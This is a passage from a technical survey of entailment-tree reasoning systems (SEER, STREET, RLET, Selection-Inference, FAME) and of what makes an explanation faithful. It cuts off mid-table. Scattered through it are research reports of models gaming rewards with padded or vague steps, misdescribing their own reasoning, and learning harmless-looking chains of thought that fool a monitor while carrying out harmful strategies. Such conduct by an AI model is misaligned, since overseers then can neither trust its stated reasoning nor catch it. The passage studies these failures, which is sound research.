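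In 50 imperfect Task 2 trees, the main error was choosing the wrong premises in 62%, stopping too early in 18% and drawing a bad intermediate conclusion in 10%. The other 10% were valid trees that the metric had rejected. On Task 3, 58% of the errors occurred because the retriever had missed a gold leaf, which no change to the return can fix.

FAME takes 30.8 seconds per tree, according to its own paper, compared with SEER's 3.9, because it explores so many continuations.

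Chen, Tang and colleagues then tested the Task 2 policy, without further training, on choosing a valid one-step tree from a set of candidates. Its first choice was right 60.3% of the time on eQASC, compared with 55.8% for METGEN and 54.0% for GPT-4. On eOBQA, a similar dataset, SEER scored 77.5% and GPT-4 85.4%. One-step trees have no branches, so these results show that the policy's judgment of premises also works on new questions, but not that it can plan larger trees for them.

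### STREET, where answers and graphs come apart

*STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the format from trees to graphs. It combines five sets of questions on science, mathematics, logic puzzles and changes to toy worlds. It has 19,096 questions and 151,093 reasoning steps, though 86% of the steps come from one dataset, SCONE, which uses toy worlds.

In a *reasoning graph*, several steps can use the same sentence, and the sentences of the question itself can be premises. The system also has to find the answer, which the graph contains, instead of starting from a hypothesis. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. Sentence 1 gives the April sales, sentence 2 the comparison with May, and sentence 3 asks the question. In the notation for entailment trees, the graph is:

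```
sent1 & sent2 -> int1: May sales were half of 48, or 24;
sent1 & sent3 & int1 -> int2: both months together come to 72;
sent3 & int2 -> answer: 72
```

Sentences 1 and 3 are each used in two steps, so this explanation is a graph rather than a tree. For graphs, SEER keeps sentences available after a step has used them. When several later steps use the same conclusion, the return formula averages the values of those steps. A conclusion that supports five good steps therefore gets no more credit than one that supports a single equally good step.

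*Answer accuracy* is the share of questions the system answers correctly. *Reasoning graph accuracy* also requires the graph to match the gold graph in structure and in the content of its conclusions. The table shows both as percentages, with answer accuracy first. The T5-large figures are from Ribeiro and colleagues, and the others are from Chen, Tang and colleagues.

| Dataset | T5-large | GPT-4 | SEER |
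|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE (toy worlds) | 69.6 / 60.0 | 66 / 32 | 72.4 / 64.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4 / 0.7 | 94 / 10 | 21.4 / 13.4 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice mathematics) | 28.7 / 0.0 | 78 / 4 | 37.6 / 8.1 |
| AR-LSAT (logic puzzles) | 28.0 / 0.0 | 32 / 2 | 33.5 / 7.2 |

SEER matches more gold graphs than the other two on every dataset, but GPT-4 answers far more of the mathematics questions correctly. On GSM8K, GPT-4 answered 47 of 50 questions correctly but matched only five gold graphs. Chen, Tang and colleagues attribute its low graph scores to hallucination. It seems more likely that GPT-4 often had a sound solution that differed from the annotated one, since it had seen only a few examples of the format, while SEER had trained on it. Even human experts who wrote graphs from scratch scored lower on AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT than on the other datasets, mainly because those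 answers can be explained in several valid ways. Answers and graphs agree most closely on SCONE, probably because a program produced its gold graphs in a uniform style.

A correct answer can also come with bad reasoning. On the EntailmentBank science questions, T5-large chose the right answer 93.5% of the time but matched only 17.1% of the graphs. The input included the gold leaves for the correct answer, so a model could often find the answer by choosing the option that resembled those facts, without combining them. On AR-LSAT, guessing among the five options gives 20% accuracy, and Ribeiro and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers to chance. In about 28% of the wrong AQUA-RAT outputs they examined, the last step gave an answer that didn't follow from that step's equation.

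### What replaces the gold tree

Gold graphs are expensive to produce: adding 14,730 steps to STREET took about 1,467 paid hours. Scoring against them also penalizes valid alternative reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer avoids both problems but does little to improve the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), models trained this way on a small sudoku wrote that they would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, but did not deduce any. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to reward the steps themselves.

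*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) still uses gold trees. It trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on Task 2 of EntailmentBank, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question, here 16, and compares each one's reward with the others'. The reward combined a format check with F1 scores for the leaves and steps. Average Overall AllCorrect rose from 9% with imitation alone to 13%, and the best model reached 20%. These scores are well below SEER's 34.7%, although SEER's policy is smaller. One difference is that these models write the whole tree at once and get a single score for it, so the reward doesn't show which steps were good.

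Senatorov and colleagues also trained models on arithmetic problems, where a program can run the graph and check its answer. Removing the comparison with a reference graph left accuracy on these problems almost unchanged, at 44.0% compared with 43.9%. A program cannot run an entailment tree, so its steps have to be checked another way.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) has a 7-billion-parameter model list the premises, rule and conclusion of each step in formal notation. A theorem prover then checks each step. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but a step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

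On hard problems from ProverQA, an artificial logic dataset, training on answers alone raised accuracy from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of solutions with both a correct answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. Training with the prover's reward gave about the same accuracy, 93.0%, but raised that share to 76.1%. A language model judged validity, so these shares are approximate, but the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

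Unlike comparison with a gold tree, the reward gives credit for any valid route to the answer. It works well here because the problems come with formulas. Ordinary science sentences are much harder to translate into logic, as the experiments on EntailmentBank showed. The reward also scores the solution as a whole, so one bad step lowers the credit for every other step by the same amount.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether the supplied evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning, and combines this judgment with the correctness of the answer in the reward. *GRACE* (2026) trains a smaller model on annotated steps to make a similar judgment. The paper calls a step "faithful" if the context supports it, whether or not the step reflects how the reasoning model reached its answer.

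Such rewards can encourage padding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence a reward of 1 if a detector finds support for it and −1 if not. The models learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the method also needs a penalty for sentences without new information. SEER's penalty for redundant steps serves a similar purpose.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a step credit only if it makes the model's confidence in the correct answer higher than it was after any earlier step. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) treats the steps as a network and uses the model's attention (the weights that control how much each part of a text influences the next) to measure how much of the flow to the conclusion depends on each step. Neither method needs a gold tree, but both measure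 a step's influence rather than its validity, and a false step can also raise the model's confidence.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on mathematical solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. Adding up its rewards made training collapse. The models stopped solving the problems and instead produced general remarks about how to approach them, which scored well.

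They replaced the sum with a minimum. Suppose four steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4. Without discounting, the summed returns are 1.7, 0.8, −0.1 and 0.4, so the first two steps get the highest returns even though the solution went wrong. Under the new rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst reward, −0.5, and the steps after it get 0. Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained on correct answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. The rule resembles the weakest-step scores for trees, but it still depends on the order of the steps, so a sound step on one branch loses credit if a later step on another branch is bad.

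*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) rewards graphs that are well formed, have few disconnected pieces and contain a path to the final answer. A program can check these properties with little computation, but a graph can have all of them and still consist of invalid inferences. *GraphPO* (2026) samples several solutions and merges the points at which they have reached the same intermediate result. It then uses the final outcomes to reward the steps between those points, so the credit for each step depends on the outcomes it tends to lead to.

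In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether credit should follow dependencies or time. They trained models to carry out tasks such as online shopping, where some requirements depend on others. If a customer wants a lotion of a certain size, scent and price, choosing a body wash fails the product requirement. The size and scent requirements depend on that one, but the price requirement does not.

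A language model reads each finished attempt and marks which requirements each action met, broke or repaired. A met requirement counts as 1, unless it depends on a broken one *d* links away, in which case it counts as e^(−λ*d*). The reward for an action is the change in the average over the requirements. With λ = 1, choosing the body wash after everything else was in place would lower the average from 1 to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.43, giving a reward of −0.57.

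When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph of requirements with a chronological chain, the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In the chain, an early mistake reduced the credit for later progress that didn't depend on it. In RLET, earlier steps get credit from later steps that don't depend on them, but both errors come from treating order in time as dependence. Shopping is very different from textual entailment, but the effect is much larger than the six-tree difference in SEER's experiment.

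## What it means for a tree to be faithful

RLET and SEER receive the answer as part of their input and build a tree for it. A good tree from either system shows why the answer is right, but not necessarily how any system arrived at it. Papers use "faithful" to describe trees that do either of these things, and in other senses too.

### Four claims about a tree

Suppose a system answers "gravity" to the Mars question and presents the Mars tree as its explanation. A reader could take this to mean any of four things:

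- The top conclusion of the tree supports the answer (*answer support*).
- The system itself judges the statements in the tree to be true (*truthfulness*).
- The system selected the answer by means of the tree, for example by building a tree for each option and picking the option with the best one.
- The tree reports the computation that produced the answer (*faithfulness*).

A reader can check answer support from the tree and the answer. The other three claims are about the system, so checking them requires evidence from outside the tree.

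*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) gives an example in which only one of the first two claims holds. It argues that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The premises support the answer, but a model with basic knowledge of animals would reject the second premise. A model can also accept every statement in a tree without having used any of them to reach its answer.

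Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "faithful" if the answer follows from it (answer support) and "truthful" if it reflects the model's own beliefs. They count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Their test shows how the model judges the statement, but not whether the model used the statement to reach its answer.

*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FAME, also defines faithfulness as answer support, meaning that a tree is faithful if its top conclusion can support the chosen option. FAME measures this by averaging the similarity between the top conclusion and the hypothesis with a verifier model's estimate of whether the conclusion entails the hypothesis. Both scores depend only on those two sentences, so they would be the same if the system had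 picked the option at random.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) defines a system as faithful if its computations mirror the logical definition of a valid argument. In the paper's system, one model selects premises, another draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question, and the final conclusion determines the answer. This definition is closest to requiring that the system use the tree to select its answer, but it also requires each step to be valid. A system that reached its answers through invalid steps would therefore be unfaithful in this sense, even if its explanations described those steps accurately.

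ROSCOE, a set of automatic scores for written reasoning, also uses the word. Its "Faithfulness" score measures how well the steps match the text of the problem. It does not measure whether they match the model's computation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used.

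One of their examples closely matches how most tree builders work, although their paper came out a year before EntailmentBank. In the example, a separate component explains a model's decisions after being trained on explanations that people wrote. This training makes its explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation, because people can't tell whether it matches the model's reasoning. If they could, they wouldn't need the explanation. Tests shouldn't use gold labels either, because these show what the model should have done, and a faithful explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning even when the answer is wrong.

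An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. By these standards, neither a match with the gold tree nor a human rating of the steps is evidence of faithfulness.

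They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so critics can always find some input on which it departs from the model's reasoning. A seven-node tree can't list the billions of calculations inside a language model. It is more useful to ask whether the tree gets the important parts of the reasoning right for a given task or type of question.

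Later papers have tried to define those important parts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a chain of thought faithful if it is "procedurally correct" and accurately reflects the model's decision process. This definition excludes accurate reports of bad reasoning. In the dark room example, a builder wrongly concluded that the person outside could see the person inside. If a question answering system had used that inference to reach its answer, an accurate tree would include the bad step.

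In a revised version, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as a correct *causal abstraction* of the computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the important causes and their relations right. They list four criteria:

- *Causal relevance*: replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
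- *Completeness*: the explanation discloses every critical cause.
- *Soundness*: the steps are good reasoning.

They no longer treat soundness as a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. (The paper still describes the four criteria as jointly necessary, which doesn't fit with this.)

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be complete to be faithful. In a common test, they add a hint to the question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the hint changes the model's answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, they call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that such reasoning may only be incomplete, since the steps it contains may have influenced the answer. For some models, over half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed a different test of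 faithfulness. The distinction is sound, but an omission can still mislead. If a system answered "gravity" mainly because of a professor's hint, a tree about planets and orbits would leave out what a user most needs to know.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that different faithfulness tests can rank explanations in opposite orders when the explanations pick out parts of the input. One test keeps only the parts the explanation names and checks whether the model still favors its answer. Another removes those parts and checks whether the model's support for the answer drops. Suppose either of two facts is enough for a model to answer "gravity". An explanation that names only one of them passes the first test but fails the second, because the other fact still supports the answer.

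Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test has to depend on what an explanation is meant to show about the model and what people will use the explanation for. An entailment tree is a stronger claim than a list of facts because it also specifies which premises led to which conclusion. A test that only removes leaves can't confirm those links.

### Two systems with the same tree

Two hypothetical systems help distinguish the four claims. The first looks up the Mars question in a stored table of questions and answers and returns "gravity". The second accepts the four leaf facts as true, combines them exactly as in the Mars tree and also returns "gravity". Each then passes its question and answer to the same tree builder, which produces the Mars tree both times.

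| Claim | Lookup system | Inference system |
|---|---|---|
| The tree supports the answer | Yes | Yes |
| The system judges the statements in the tree to be true | No, it only stores answers | Yes |
| The system selected the answer by means of the tree | No | No |
| The tree reports the computation that produced the answer | No | Yes |

The two trees are identical, so no inspection of the tree, however careful, can show which system gave the answer.

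The inference system's tree is accurate even though the system had its answer before the tree existed, so a tree can be faithful without having been used to select the answer. This accuracy is not due to the builder, which would have produced the same tree for the lookup system. A reader who doesn't know which system is running therefore has no reason to treat the tree as an account of how the system reached its answer.

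Conversely, a tree can determine a system's answer without showing why that answer won. This happens if the system builds a tree for every option and picks the highest-scoring one, but the scoring model simply gives higher scores to trees that share many words with the question.

If a developer corrects a leaf fact, the original inference system's answer may change, but the original lookup system's answer will not. If the lookup table contains a wrong answer about Venus, a developer cannot detect the error from the Mars tree.

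The difference hardly matters to a student who only wants to know why the answer is gravity. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view of medical systems, that an explanation based on textbook knowledge still helps a doctor check a correct diagnosis even if the model reached it by copying from similar cases. They object that such explanations can encourage too much trust and hide biases that are visible only in the actual computation.

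The thought experiment also conflicts with an assumption that, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness rely on: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, if the two systems always gave the same answers, a method that explained them differently would be unfaithful, but in this case a faithful method should explain them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without defending it.

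Real models can combine lookup and inference. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, along with other features that calculated the result. When asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

### The argument about post-hoc trees

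A *post-hoc* explanation is one that a system builds after the answer is already fixed. The argument that such a tree can't be faithful goes as follows:

1. The builder receives the answer, inside the hypothesis, before it writes any step.
2. A tree cannot produce an answer that existed before the tree did.
3. Therefore, the tree did not produce the answer.
4. A tree that did not produce the answer cannot report how the system reached it.
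5. Therefore, the tree justifies the answer but does not report how the system reached it.

Premise 1 is true of all three EntailmentBank tasks because Dalvi and colleagues include the hypothesis, the question and the answer in every input. The answers come from the exam's answer key, so there is no computation behind them for the tree to describe until someone connects the tree builder to a system that answers questions.

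The premise is not true of some systems that put an answer at the root, because they build a tree for each option before choosing one. Each hypothesis then contains only a candidate answer, and the trees can help decide between the candidates.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but premise 4 is false as it stands. Most reports come after the events they describe and can still be accurate, as when a chess player explains a move after making it. The inference system's tree is another counterexample, since it is accurate but played no part in producing the answer. Premises 1 and 2 therefore imply only that the tree didn't cause the answer, not that it misdescribes how the system got there.

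The argument works better if premise 4 requires a connection between the report and the events. The chess player's explanation counts as a report because it draws on a memory of choosing the move. But the inputs to EntailmentWriter, METGEN, RLET and SEER contain no information about the internal workings of the system that gave the answer, so they would build the same tree whatever those workings were. If the tree matches the computation, it is either by coincidence or because the answering system and the annotators both follow textbook reasoning.

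This version has the weaker conclusion that the tree is no evidence of how the system reached its answer. Even so, it would follow that relying on the tree as a report of that process is a mistake.

If the same model gives the answer and then builds the tree, the tree may be connected to how the model reached the answer, because both tasks draw on the same stored knowledge. But a model can still misdescribe its own method, as the addition example shows, so the connection needs testing.

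### What stepwise builders show

RLET's trees come with a record of the sentence pairs it considered, the probability of each and the ones it chose. One could therefore argue that trees built step by step do represent a real computation.

RLET's choices and probabilities record the computation that built the tree. When RLET combines the two facts about Mars, its record of that choice is accurate, and a developer can use it to find where RLET went wrong. The record does not show how the system reached the answer "gravity", because RLET's choices and probabilities would have been the same if the answer had come from the lookup system.

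The record is incomplete even as an account of the builder. It shows that one pair scored higher than another, but not what in DeBERTa's calculations caused the difference. The conclusions the reader sees did not influence the builder's choices, since by default BART adds them afterwards.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that a system can make its intermediate choices visible and still hide the real decision. In the two-part systems it examines, a *selector* highlights some words of a text, and a *predictor* makes the decision from those words alone. Many researchers accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably received nothing else. But the selector reads the whole text, so it can make the decision itself and encode it in the highlights, for instance by highlighting the beginning of the text for one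 answer and the end for another.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the highlights contained such information. They trained another model to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the guesses were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The design allows the predictor to use the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

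The defense of stepwise builders would be much stronger if the builder didn't receive the answer and the system took its answer from the top of the tree.

### RLET without the answer

Liu and colleagues tried the first half of this by replacing the hypothesis with the question alone in the input to RLET's policy. RLET then also had to write the final conclusion itself, whereas it normally copies the hypothesis. The table shows the percentage of trees that were entirely correct in each respect, with and without the answer.

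| | Task 1, with answer | Task 1, without | Task 2, with answer | Task 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 100.0 | 100.0 | 39.0 | 20.9 |
| Steps | 40.7 | 38.5 | 28.4 | 17.7 |
| Intermediate conclusions | 36.3 | 23.5 | 28.6 | 14.7 |
| Overall AllCorrect | 34.8 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 |

On Task 1, Overall AllCorrect fell by 11.9 points, or about 40 of the 340 test trees. The step score fell by only 2.2 points, or about seven trees, so RLET combined the facts almost as well without the answer. Most of the overall drop comes from how conclusions are scored. A copied hypothesis always counts as a correct final conclusion. When BART has to write that sentence, it can repeat mistakes from lower steps, and the scoring program may also mark a good sentence wrong because of its wording.

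The drop on Task 2 reflects a real loss of ability, since the share of trees with exactly the right leaves fell by almost half, a difference of about 62 trees. This may be because the question has less in common with the leaves than the hypothesis does. The Mars question, for example, mentions Mars, the Sun and an orbit but not gravity, so it has less in common with the leaf "gravity causes orbits" than the hypothesis has. RLET's usual performance on Task 2 therefore depends heavily on working towards a known answer.

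Reinforcement learning still helped. Without it, Overall AllCorrect was 20.6% on Task 1 and 7.7% on Task 2.

Premise 1 of the post-hoc argument no longer applies to this version of RLET, but the experiment doesn't show that RLET can answer questions by building trees. The input still includes all the gold leaves, which the annotators chose because they knew the answer. On Task 1 the input includes no other facts, so a sentence such as "gravity causes orbits" nearly reveals the answer. Liu and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the final conclusion answered the question correctly.

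Newer language models may depend less on knowing the answer. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correct answers to problems and tested whether their reasoning improved. When the models had to find errors in written solutions, 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. When the models wrote their own reasoning, having the answer helped all four on only one of four datasets. These tasks differ a lot from Task 2, and the models may already have known many of the answers, so the results don't conflict with RLET's.

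### What a reward for matching gold trees teaches

RLET's reward for a step depends on the tree it has built and the gold tree, not on the system that answered the question. It would earn the same reward for the Mars tree whether it was explaining the lookup system or the inference system. Training therefore teaches it to build the tree the annotators would have written, regardless of where the answer came from.

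This agrees with faithfulness as long as the answering system reasons as the annotators did. Suppose instead that a system reaches "gravity" from the false belief that Mars is a moon of the Sun. A faithful tree would have to include that belief, but the builder can't include it because the tree's leaves must come from the supplied sentences. The reward would also penalize any step based on that belief and give the textbook tree the full score.

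The two can differ even when the reasoning is good. If a system had reasoned in the order of the rearranged Mars tree, using gravity last, an accurate tree would score −1 on two of its three steps.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem because EntailmentBank has gold trees only for correct answers, so this reward can't train a builder to explain a mistake. A builder trained on such trees will still produce an argument for a false hypothesis if given one. Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of Entailer, trained only on good examples, to generate bad arguments like the six-legged rabbit example. A user who asks why a system made a mistake could therefore get an argument for the wrong answer instead of an explanation of the mistake.

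If one system both decides and explains, training it to match human explanations can hide the real reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a selector that has learned to highlight the words people would highlight. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed", which would match a human explanation but conceal a prejudice.

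Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's chain of thought. Models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to write it while still carrying out harmful strategies.

Other kinds of reward don't reliably produce faithfulness either. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful if it is consistent with the answer and inserting altered reasoning changes what the model goes on to write. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), *RFEval* found that reinforcement-style training can make reasoning less faithful while accuracy stays the same.

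*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of models' explanations, using human-written ones as a reference, and compared the ratings with a measure of faithfulness based on the models' internal activations. On both datasets, models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. The paper warns that its sample is small. It also compares different models, and a stronger model may do better on both measures. The result doesn't show that training a model to match human explanations makes its explanations more faithful. Showing this for gold-tree rewards would require comparing a system's trees with its computation before and after the training, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

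## Choosing the answer by its tree

A tree can help a system choose an answer only if the system builds the tree first. Creswell and Shanahan's Selection-Inference combines facts until a conclusion matches one of the answer options. Hong and colleagues' FAME builds a tree for every option and picks the highest-scoring option.

To test their system, Creswell and Shanahan turned EntailmentBank into a question answering dataset, EntailmentBankQA, by restoring the four options that each question had in ARC. The system gets the question, some facts and the options, without a label for the correct one. As in EntailmentBank, Task 1 supplies only the gold leaves and Task 2 adds distractors. Later papers also use a harder version in which the system retrieves its own facts from the corpus.

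### Selection-Inference

Selection-Inference divides each step between two language models. The *selection* model takes the question, the options and the available sentences, and outputs the labels of the sentences to combine. Because it outputs only labels, it can't make up facts. The *inference* model takes only the selected sentences and generates a conclusion, which becomes available for later steps. Because its input doesn't include the question, no answer can leak into its conclusion.

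One question asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the options include more aircraft and more runways. The selection model first selects the facts that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model derives that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. The selection model then adds the fact that congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases, and the inference model derives that more runways usually mean less congestion.

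After each step, a third model, the *halter*, receives the question and the latest conclusion and decides whether they are enough for an answer. If so, it receives a second prompt with the conclusion and the options, but not the question, and chooses the option that most closely matches the conclusion. If the system reaches its step limit first, it returns "Unknown".

A fourth model, the *value function*, guides a search. The system generates several possible next steps, keeps the few partial results that the value function rates highest, and continues from each. Its training examples of good steps come from gold proofs. For bad steps, Creswell and Shanahan replaced one gold premise with a random sentence and had the inference model draw a conclusion from the altered premises. A good step must be valid and on the annotators' path, so the value function may undervalue valid alternatives, as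 RLET's reward does.

Creswell and Shanahan define valid reasoning formally. A step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩, where *s* is the set of selected statements and *i* is the inference. A *reasoning trace* consists of the context *C*, which is the set of given statements, and a sequence of steps. The trace is valid if it meets two conditions:

- Every selected statement is either in *C* or the inference of an earlier step. Such a trace is *connected*.
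- In every step, *i* logically follows from *s*.

Using labels satisfies the first condition almost completely. Selection-Inference used a made-up fact in only 1% of Task 1 questions and no Task 2 questions, compared with 10% and 60% for a model that wrote the proof and the answer in a single pass.

The second condition depends on the inference model. Creswell and Shanahan's guarantee of valid traces assumes that this model always draws correct conclusions. That is nearly true on ProofWriter's artificial logic problems, where it produced the right conclusion from gold premises at least 99.9% of the time. On EntailmentBank, the scoring program accepted only 64% of its conclusions as close enough in meaning to the annotators'. The program rejects some good conclusions, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Many of the gold steps also don't strictly follow from their premises, so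 even a model that imitated the annotators perfectly would not meet the definition.

The guarantee also does not cover the final answer, because the halter can match a valid conclusion to the wrong option. When Creswell and Shanahan gave the halter gold proofs, it chose the right option 88.8% of the time.

### Does the answer depend on the facts?

If a system reasons from the facts it receives, it should fail when they are the wrong ones. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on Task 1 by swapping in the facts from another question. The table shows accuracy in percent, without search:

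| System | Right facts | Facts from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 72.4 | 9.4 |
| Proof and answer in a single pass | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 50.0 | 23.0 |

Creswell and Shanahan attribute the scores in the last column to "cheating" or chance. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so chance could explain most of the two single-pass models' scores. Selection-Inference scored below chance because it can return "Unknown". The test is good evidence that Selection-Inference usually declines to answer without relevant facts, but weak evidence that the other models answered from stored knowledge.

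A second test used ProofWriter, where the system has to decide whether a statement is true or false. Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts and left only the rules, so no valid proof was possible. The single-pass model's accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, so it can't have needed a valid proof for most of its correct answers. Selection-Inference fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mainly because it returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of the problems.

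It answered the remaining 30.3% of problems. If both figures cover the same problems, nearly all of those answers were right, even though their traces could not have been valid. This is probably because the rules give some answers away. For example, if the only rule about the lion ends with "then the lion is nice", the statement that the lion is nice is probably true.

The design ensures that the final choice depends on the last conclusion, because the halter is not given the question again when it picks an option. But the selection model receives both the question and the options, so it could favor one option from the start and select facts that lead to it, much like the selectors that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

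### A tree for every option

FAME combines the question with each answer option to form a hypothesis, then tries to prove each hypothesis. Its state consists of the hypothesis, the partial tree and up to 25 sentences available as premises. A T5-large model called the controller proposes three types of action. *Retrieve* searches the corpus, using either the hypothesis or one of the available sentences as the query. *Entail* combines chosen premises into a conclusion. *End* stops the process and marks the hypothesis as proved or unproved.

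For the hypothesis that plants use chlorophyll to produce sugar in photosynthesis, FAME took five actions:

```
retrieve: hypothesis
entail:   sent6 & sent10 -> int1: photosynthesis converts carbon
          dioxide, water and sunlight into sugar
retrieve: int1
entail:   int1 & sent3 -> int2: plants use chlorophyll to produce
          sugar in photosynthesis
end:      proved
```

The first step combines the fact that photosynthesis turns these ingredients into carbohydrates with the fact that carbohydrates are made of sugars. The second search uses the resulting conclusion to find new facts, and the last step adds one about chlorophyll.

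The final conclusion repeats the hypothesis word for word, perhaps partly because the module that writes conclusions receives the hypothesis along with the premises. Hong and colleagues included the hypothesis to make the conclusions more relevant, but the module can then copy it instead of inferring a conclusion from the premises, which Selection-Inference is designed to prevent. The risk is greater here than in EntailmentBank's own tasks because three of the four hypotheses are false.

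### Scoring a partial tree

A *state verifier* gives each state a score *V*, which is the average of two parts. The first is the average validity of the steps so far, which a trained model rates from 0 to 1. The second is FAME's measure of answer support, the average of the top conclusion's similarity to the hypothesis and its entailment rating.

Suppose a tree has two steps with ratings of 0.9 and 0.7. Its top conclusion has a similarity of 0.6 to the hypothesis and an entailment rating of 0.8. Then:

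- validity = (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8
- answer support = (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7
- *V* = (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75

Averaging penalizes a bad step only lightly. If the tree had a third step rated 0.1 and its answer support stayed the same, *V* would fall only to about 0.63. NLProofS, which scores a tree by its weakest step, would give it at most 0.1.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, the question is how long the Moon takes to complete one revolution around the Earth. To prove the option "7 days", FAME combined the fact that a revolution takes one month with the fact that a week has seven days, and concluded that a revolution takes 7 days. This conclusion seems to come from the false hypothesis. The verifier rated the step's validity at 0.0009, but the conclusion matched the hypothesis perfectly, so the state still scored 0.50. The tree for the correct option, "30 days", scored 0.99.

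Both parts of the score help FAME choose answers. On the development questions, accuracy was 67.7% with the full verifier, 61.0% without the validity part and 52.9% without answer support. A system can therefore answer most of these questions correctly without checking whether its steps are valid.

### Monte-Carlo planning

A step can be valid without helping to prove the answer, so choosing the step that looks best each time may miss a good tree. FAME looks ahead with Monte-Carlo planning, a type of search best known from programs that play Go. It explores possible sequences of actions and uses the results to decide which sequences to explore next.

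For each action *a* in a state *s*, the search keeps three numbers. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the likelihood the controller assigned to the action, *N*(*s*, *a*) is how often the search has tried it, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates its value from the states it has led to. One round of the search, called a simulation, has three stages.

**Selection.** Starting from the initial state, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest value of

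*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, ·)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

where Σ *N*(*s*, ·) is the number of times it has tried any action from *s*, and *c* is 0.2. The first term favors actions that have worked well. The second favors actions that the controller considers likely but the search has rarely tried. For example, suppose the search has taken nine actions from a state:

| Action | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Second term | Total |
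|---|---|---|---|---|---|
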